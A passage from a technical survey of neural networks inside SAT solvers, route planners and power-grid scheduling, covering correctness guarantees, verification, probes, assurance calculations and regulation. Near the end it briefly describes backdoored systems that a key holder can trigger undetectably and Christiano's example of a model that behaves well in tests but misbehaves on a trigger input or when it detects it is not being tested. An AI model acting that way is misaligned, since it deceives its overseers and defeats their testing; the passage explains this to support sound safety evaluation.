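| 2023 | 251 | 251 | −0.5% |
| 2024 | 264 | 266 | −0.9% |
| 2025 | 253 | 256 | −2.8% |

The penalised average counts each unfinished formula as taking twice the time limit. With the network, CaDiCaL solved nine more unsatisfiable formulas over the three years but four fewer satisfiable ones. The net gain of five out of 1,200 may well be chance, since any change to the branching order affects which formulas finish just before the time limit.

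Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, found a similar contrast. Their network predicts a branching order before the search starts. It sped up solvers considerably on random 3-SAT formulas and on generated formulas that imitate industrial ones, including some much larger than the training formulas, but it didn't help on formulas with very many variables or on harder industrial ones. They attribute this partly to the solver's own rules, which quickly overwrite the predicted order.

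Bad advice can't make these solvers give a wrong answer, but it can slow them down, so some problems will go unanswered if there is a deadline. Running the ordinary solver on a second processor alongside the guided one limits the slowdown.

### Hybrids that lose the guarantee

Some hybrids let the network make decisions that the exact solver can't undo. The table shows which claims remain reliable, assuming the conventional parts have no bugs.

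| What the network does | Solutions it helps find | Claims that no solution, or no better one, exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses branches in an exact solver | valid | reliable |
| Supplies a starting assignment or route | valid | reliable |
| Permanently fixes variables or removes roads before the search | valid | may be wrong |
| Predicts bounds that the solver uses unchecked to skip branches | valid | may be wrong |
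| Builds the solution without an exact solver | valid if they pass a check | none |

Suppose a network fixes b and c as true in (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c). The exact solver correctly finds that the reduced formula is unsatisfiable, although the original has two satisfying assignments. A checker would accept a proof that the reduced formula is unsatisfiable, so the user must check the proof against the original.

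Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HyCO*, combined two neural solvers with no exact solver. One network builds the first part of a route city by city, then a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a solution, proposes ways to complete it. The program outputs the shortest complete route it has found. They prove that, under assumptions about how each network's errors grow, switching at the best moment gives a lower expected excess length than using either network alone. That moment is defined only on average, so the program has to estimate it from the first network's uncertainty and the disagreement between the two. Because the theorem doesn't limit the excess length of an individual route, a user who needs a guarantee for one map still has to compute a lower bound.

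### Models trained to prove their answers

A network can also learn to produce the certificate itself. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call such a network a self-proving model in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), whose peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. The model outputs an answer and then has to prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a fixed program that people wrote and analysed by hand, and it may send several rounds of queries before it accepts or rejects.

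The guarantees are of two kinds:

- Soundness holds for every input x and every wrong answer y. Whatever the model does, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s, a small number fixed in advance.
- Verifiability is an average. It is the probability β that, for an input drawn from a distribution μ, the model outputs an answer and convinces the verifier that it is right.

A model with verifiability β therefore answers correctly on at least a fraction β − s of inputs from μ. If the inputs come from another distribution, β may fall to zero, but the verifier still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

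Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 21, the answer is 3, and the proof is the pair (−2, 3), because 30·(−2) + 21·3 = 3. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 3 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 30 and 21 also divides the left side, so it divides 3 and can't be larger than 3. No pair can prove a wrong answer, so here s = 0.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. When it learned only to output answers, it was right 99.8% of the time. When it also learned to imitate accepted proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised the share of proved answers to 78.3%. A model that learned to write out intermediate steps proved the most answers, 96.0%, and got 98.6% right. The verifier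 rejected the rest of this model's answers, both the 2.6% that were right but unproved and the 1.4% that were wrong.

A fast method for computing greatest common divisors has been known since antiquity. For satisfiable formulas, a self-proving model would be a network that outputs assignments. Unsatisfiable formulas are harder, but interaction can replace an exponentially long proof with a short exchange between a prover and a verifier. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem solvable with polynomial memory has such an interactive proof, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation.

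Take the unsatisfiable formula (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬b. We turn it into the polynomial

P(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b)

which is 1 if the values 0 and 1 satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. The prover has to show that the sum of P over all four assignments is 0. (The arithmetic is modulo a large prime.)

1. The prover sends g(a) = P(a, 0) + P(a, 1) = a(1 − a). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0.
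2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5. Since g(5) = −20, the prover now has to show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −20.
3. The prover sends h(b) = P(5, b) = −4(5 − 4b)(1 − b). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −20.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and computes P(5, 3) = −56 directly. This matches h(3), so it accepts.

If the formula were satisfiable, the prover would have to send a false polynomial, which agrees with the true one at only a few points. With 100 variables, 430 clauses and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier would accept with probability below 10⁻²⁵. The verifier's choices must be random. *iSMC* (2026), which presents a program that interactively certifies its checks of system designs, notes that interaction adds power only if the verifier is probabilistic. Otherwise a prover could predict the questions and write down all the answers in advance, as an ordinary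 certificate.

Although the conversation is short, the prover has to add up about 10³⁰ terms to compute its first message directly for a formula with 100 variables. Unless NP is contained in P/poly, no polynomial-size networks could prove unsatisfiability this way for every unsatisfiable formula, so a trained model could at best have high verifiability on some distribution.

Training data is also hard to get when proofs are hard to find. We can draw a proof first and build a matching instance around it, but Amit and colleagues warn that models may then learn the generator's patterns, much as Yehuda and colleagues found for query containment. The alternative is to reward the model for accepted proofs, but this works only if it already produces some accepted proofs.

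Checking each answer relies on the verifier being correct. Some systems train the verifier too. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), for example, trains one to estimate the probability that a solution is right. Such a verifier can be wrong, and measuring its error rate on a sample brings back the original problem of judging a network from a sample. People who check a written argument also make mistakes, whereas *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly.

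### Verifying the network itself

Instead of checking each answer, we could try to prove once that the network is right on every input. This is hard even for simple properties. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. Their result applies to networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, x).

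The proof turns a formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, ¬x becomes 1 − x, and each clause becomes one ReLU unit. For (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c), the three units compute

- y₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)
- y₂ = 1 − max(0, a − c)
- y₃ = 1 − max(0, b + c − 1)

and the output is y₁ + y₂ + y₃. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, all three are 1 and the output is 3. With a = b = c = 1, y₃ is 0 and the output is 2. An output of 3 therefore means that the assignment satisfies every clause.

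Inputs between 0 and 1 need extra care, because a = b = c = 0.5 also gives 3. We can exclude such inputs by adding an output x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x and requiring it to be 0, which happens only if x is 0 or 1. (The expression that Katz and colleagues use for this purpose doesn't work as printed, because it also allows 0.5. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a repaired proof in 2021.)

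Neural networks can sometimes be verified even though the problem is NP-complete. A simple method considers both cases of every ReLU unit, zero and positive, which for 300 units means up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The Reluplex program splits a unit into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 networks of 300 units each, early prototypes for a system that prevents drones from colliding with other aircraft. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

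Proving that a network decides SAT takes much more than this. Correctness isn't a linear constraint on the output, so we first have to express it in a form that a verifier can handle. We can use the check for contradictory answers to do this if the network also accepts formulas with some variables already set. Suppose the network is right whenever no variables are left, and calls any other formula satisfiable exactly when it does the same for at least one of the two formulas we get by setting the next variable to true or false. Then it is right on formulas with one variable left, therefore on those with two, and so on up to the largest size we checked.

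The verifier would have to analyze three copies of the network at once to show that no formula up to that size produces a contradiction. By a rough count, one run of NeuroSAT on a 40-variable formula updates about a million numbers, while each aircraft network has 300 units. NeuroSAT also uses smooth functions that Reluplex doesn't support.

### What probes find inside route planners

Another approach is to look inside a network for signs that it has learned something relevant. *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used probes to examine three neural route planners, AM, POMO and LEHD. A probe is a simple model, here a linear one, trained to predict some property of an instance from the numbers inside the trained network. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain information about the property in a form that a simple model can use.

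The first experiment tested whether a probe could predict the distance from the current city to each unvisited one. A linear probe explained none of the variation in distance at the network's input stage. After the network's layers had processed the map, the probe explained 25% of the variation for AM, 20% for POMO and 94% for LEHD. A probe that could also use products of the numbers it read explained 71% at AM's input stage and between 79% and 94% after the layers.

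Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a probe could distinguish roads on the shortest route from roads that look good because they lead to a nearby city but aren't on that route. At AM's input stage, the probe did no better than chance. After the layers, given one random road of each kind, the probe with products scored the road on the shortest route higher 83% of the time for AM and 86% for POMO and LEHD. Probes generally did better on deeper layers than on the first. They conclude that the planners have learned to avoid short-sighted choices, and used their findings to suggest a small code change that may help one of the planners generalise.

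The probes show that the networks do more than look for the nearest city, which a test score alone might not reveal. But a probe's accuracy is also an average over sampled maps, so it has the same limits as a test score. The network may also contain information that it doesn't use to pick the next city. Even at 86% accuracy, the probe ranks the wrong road higher about one time in seven, and a route through 100 cities takes about 100 choices. LEHD represented distances best but still produced poor routes on Feng and colleagues' large maps.

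## Relying on neural solvers where errors are costly

A delivery route that is 5% too long wastes some fuel. But in other applications, a wrong answer can hide a fault in a chip or leave customers without electricity, and people may not notice the error in time.

### A missed defect in a chip

To compare a new circuit with a trusted one, engineers write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes their outputs differ, then run a SAT solver on it. A satisfying assignment gives an input that exposes a defect, and the engineers can try that input on both circuits. A wrong "satisfiable" answer therefore wastes a little time, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer lets a defect go into production.

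Random tests are a poor substitute for this comparison. In 1994, a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because a table in the chip lacked a few entries. Intel estimated that the error would affect one in nine billion random divisions. At that rate, a billion random tests would have had an 89% chance of missing it. Replacing the chips cost Intel about $475 million.

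Engineers rely on conventional solvers for this work, and these can produce proofs. A network can safely choose branches for such a solver, but NeuroSAT's "unsatisfiable" comes without a proof and is far too unreliable to use here.

### An infeasible plan for a power grid

Grid operators decide in advance which generators to switch on, a problem called unit commitment. As *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) points out, they must commit before they fully know the demand. The plan must cover demand in every period and keep every power line within its capacity, usually even if any one line fails. A plan that violates any of these requirements is infeasible. If nobody notices, lines may overload or operators may have to disconnect customers.

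In *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation*, Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026) trained a network to predict which generators should run in each hour. They tested it on benchmark grids with 118 and 500 nodes, but not on a working grid. The network's own plans were infeasible on 95% of the 43 test days for the smaller grid and on all 30 for the larger one.

A repair step then switched on the cheapest extra generators wherever a plan failed, and an ordinary optimiser set each generator's output. Every resulting plan was feasible. On the smaller grid, the plans cost 2.9% more than an exact solver's, and the exact solver took 161 times as long. On the larger grid, they cost 0.2% more, and the exact solver took 16 times as long.

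The repair step therefore provides the safety, and the network mainly saves time. There is also little evidence that the combination is reliable. By the rule of three, 43 days without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, or roughly 25 days a year. That bound is optimistic because the test data contained only eight distinct daily demand patterns. The grid model is also a linear approximation, so a plan that is feasible in the model could still overload a real line.

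*A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (2026) also reports that all plans were feasible after correction. But its test grid had a single node, so it had no lines that could overload.

In a related problem, the operator has already chosen the generators and only sets their output. A network can speed this up by predicting which line limits will matter, so the optimiser can ignore the rest. On the 500-node grid, this cut the median time from 173 seconds to 2.15 milliseconds, but 4.6% of the plans broke a limit before repair. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi then tried a fixed list of every limit that had mattered in the training data. It took 2.22 milliseconds and produced no infeasible plans in 3,000 tests. Enforcing an unnecessary limit doesn't change the best plan, so leaving limits out gained almost nothing. Running an unnecessary generator costs money, which is why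 learning helped with unit commitment.

### Poor plans and unsafe plans

Saeed, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *N(CO)²*, planned routes for a robot with limited energy, such as one that measures soil moisture in a field. Each stop has a reward, and the energy needed to reach it is uncertain. A poor plan collects little reward. An unsafe plan is too likely to use up the energy before the robot reaches its goal. They therefore look for the route with the highest reward that satisfies

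P(energy used > energy available) ≤ P_f

where P_f is the permitted failure probability. A network trained on maps of 50 points suggests the next stop. Before adding it to the route, the program simulates the energy use 100 times and rejects the stop if too many simulations exceed the budget.

In 12 simulated tests on maps of 52 to 280 points, the limit P_f was 5% or 10%. The network's routes exceeded the limit in two tests, by one percentage point each. Gurobi, a commercial solver given a standard formulation of the problem and a time limit, exceeded it in nine tests, by up to six points. On the largest map with P_f at 10%, the network's route also collected more reward than Gurobi's (79.4 compared with 62.3). On the smallest map, Gurobi's route was slightly better.

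A simple hand-made rule that used the same simulation check exceeded the limit in three tests, by at most one point. So the check kept the routes close to the limit, and the network increased their reward.

The check can also be wrong. With only 100 simulations, a route with a true failure probability of 15% passes a 10% limit about one time in ten. The simulations also use an assumed probability distribution for the energy costs, which may be wrong after heavy rain.

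A 5% risk may be acceptable for a soil robot, but aviation needs much lower failure rates. For large aeroplanes, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

### An assurance argument with numbers

Suppose a grid operator wants to use a neural network to update its generation plan every five minutes, or about 100,000 times a year. The operator specifies the conditions in which it will use the network, for example that demand is within 20% of the forecast and at most one line is out of service. A monitor checks each input against these conditions and sends any input outside them to an exact solver. Otherwise the network produces a plan, a second program checks it, and the exact solver replaces any plan that fails the check.

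The figures below are invented, but the calculation would be the same with real ones.

| Factor | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the stated conditions | 1 in 1,000 | last year's records |
| Share of these that the monitor misses | 10% | engineers' estimate |
| Network's error rate inside the conditions | at most 0.03% | 10,000 tests without an error |
| Network's error rate outside them | 100% | pessimistic assumption |
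| Wrong plans that the check accepts | 1% | 300 planted errors, all caught |
| Fallback runs that miss the deadline | 2% | timing on ordinary inputs |

Inside the conditions, the network produces up to 30 wrong plans a year, and the check accepts 0.3 of them on average. Another 100 inputs a year are outside the conditions. The monitor misses 10 of these, the network gets all 10 wrong, and the check accepts 0.1 of those plans on average. In total, the operator uses about 0.4 wrong plans a year, or two every five years.

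Each year, the fallback has to handle the 90 inputs that the monitor catches and about 40 plans that fail the check. It misses the deadline 2% of the time, or 2.6 times a year, so late plans make up most of the three failures a year. Running 100,000 tests instead of 10,000, again without an error, would reduce the total only from 3.0 to 2.2. If the monitor also raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs, the fallback would run about 1,000 more times a year and miss another 20 deadlines.

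A wrong plan that passes the check may be more dangerous than a late one, because nobody knows it is wrong. The number of such plans depends mostly on the share of wrong plans that the check accepts, which is 1% in the fifth row. If the check accepted every wrong plan, 40 a year would pass instead of 0.4.

The 10,000 tests provide no evidence for that 1%. The network made no errors in them, so the engineers had no real wrong plans to try the check on. They had to plant errors, and could plant only the kinds they thought of. The network and the check may also share a fault. If both use an outdated capacity for some line, the network can overload that line and the check will accept the plan. More tests with the same outdated figure would not reveal the problem.

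The monitor's 10% is just as uncertain, because testing it on inputs from inside the stated conditions can't measure how often it misses inputs from outside them. The operator also can't present the total as a 95% bound, since only two of the rows are based on such a bound.

### When conditions change

Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi show that a method that worked perfectly can fail after the grid changes. They took one line or generator out of service at a time in the 118-node grid, which gave 221 configurations. About eight line limits mattered in each configuration, but 57 mattered in at least one. When they listed every limit that had mattered in one group of configurations, a limit missing from the list mattered in 16.9% of new configurations. The problem almost disappeared on a grid with 2,000 nodes, so it doesn't affect every network.

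They also calculated a statistical guarantee for such lists. They rank the limits by how many configurations need them and enforce the top λ. Using n separate configurations, they choose the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the share of those configurations that need a limit outside the list. The probability that a new configuration needs a missing limit is then at most α, on average over repeated draws. With 40 configurations, α can't be lower than 1/41, or 2.4%, even if the list never fails.

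The configurations used for the calculation must be separate from those used for the ranking. When the researchers reused the same ones, a list that should have failed at most 5% of the time failed 16.4% of the time. The guarantee also holds only if new configurations come from the same pool as the old ones, which would no longer be true with new power stations or more extreme summers.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general limit of this kind. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and then used in a snowy region. Suppose a condition such as snow occurs in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of inputs in use, and raises the expected loss by L. However we estimate the risk in use from m random tests, there is some system for which our expected error is at least

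(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

If snow occurs in one test in 100,000 but on half of all trips, and always causes a failure, 10,000 tests leave an expected error of at least 11 percentage points. The theorem concerns the worst possible system, so a real car may handle snow well. The theorem also assumes the tester sees no inputs from actual use.

The best approach is therefore to test on samples from actual use. The operator could have an exact solver recompute a random 1% of plans, which gives 1,000 test cases a year. If none contains an error, the error rate for that year is at most 0.3%. This result comes too late to prevent the year's failures, and conditions may have changed again by then. Retraining the network on recent inputs may help it adapt, but *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021) notes that testers are expected to repeat their scenarios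 after every update.

### When someone chooses the inputs

The error rate in the third row is a poor guide if someone chooses inputs to make the network fail. In many electricity markets, companies submit the costs and limits of their own generators. A company could look for figures that make the network favour its plants or produce an infeasible plan. The attacks on NeuroSAT show that small changes to an input can be enough to make a network fail.

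The supplier of the network could be an opponent too. Srivastava proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key can trigger unsafe behaviour that no efficient tester without the key can detect.

An exact check still protects the operator here, because it works on every input, including those an opponent chose. If it compares the plan with every line limit and its data are right, no infeasible plan can pass. But an opponent can still overload the exact solver that serves as the fallback. If 5% of the year's plans fail the check, the solver runs 5,000 times and, at a 2% miss rate, misses 100 deadlines.

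### When the fallback is too slow

The 2% is probably too low, because the operator measured it on ordinary inputs. The fallback receives inputs that the network got wrong or the monitor flagged, and these may be harder for the exact solver too.

Repairing the network's plan can also take an unpredictable amount of time. *Solving Unit Commitment Problems with Graph Neural Network based Initial Commitment Prediction* (2025) notes this about a common repair method and therefore tries quicker rules first. The repair step in *UNION* (2026), a system for real-time grid control, may stop because it can't find an acceptable change or reaches its iteration limit, and the operator then still needs another plan.

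One remedy is to start the exact solver at the same time as the network, so that the solver has the full five minutes. Another is to keep past schedules in reserve, but sometimes none of them is feasible. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi tried the schedules from the 50 most similar past days and found no feasible one on 3 of 43 test days for the smaller grid and 5 of 30 for the larger. Trying the schedules from every past day in their data didn't help.

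*Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) avoids a separate repair step. A language model fixes the generator choices that rarely change from day to day, and a conventional solver makes the remaining choices while enforcing every limit. Any plan the solver returns is feasible in its model, but fixing the wrong choices can make the plan more expensive or leave no feasible plan. The solver can also run out of time.

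The operator needs an emergency action that doesn't depend on solving a hard problem. A grid operator can disconnect some customers to protect the rest, and a soil robot can stop where it is. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designers have to prepare a safe alternative in advance.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for this kind of argument. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

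The discussion paper *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring and control over changes to the system. Developers must also control how they collect, select and label their data, and how representative the data are.

EASA requires an operational design domain for the learned component itself, stating the conditions in which the component must work as expected. The domain must also provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data", as quoted in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, observed that EASA specified some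 properties of these domains but gave developers no format or method for defining them.

The lack of a method matters for neural solvers because the obvious descriptions of an instance are poor indicators of how hard it is to solve. Fravel and colleagues found a formula that took over a thousand times as long to solve as a typical one with the same numbers of variables and clauses. An operational design domain that specified only size would include both formulas. Representative data would contain very few formulas as hard as the first, so the robustness tests would have to add them deliberately.

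The European Union's AI Act has similar requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in electricity supply. Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data that reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number, so developers still have to justify an acceptable error rate for each use.

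### Inputs that testers can't produce

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, make a similar argument about tests of behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Nobody has published the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. Testers can't produce such an input, but someone may publish the factors later, and the model would then misbehave. Good test results can therefore support a claim about average behaviour on similar inputs, but they don't bound the worst case. Christiano proposes letting testers describe an input without producing it, for example as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would misbehave on such inputs, which requires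 tools for examining the model's internals that the model can't deceive. Tests of neural solvers have a similar weakness, because a test generator can miss inputs that later occur in use. But the alignment argument also covers models that look for signs of being tested, which a SAT solver that fails on unfamiliar formulas doesn't do. A user can also check a satisfying assignment in a fraction of a second, while good behaviour often has no certificate. For example, no known program can reliably confirm that a piece of advice is honest.
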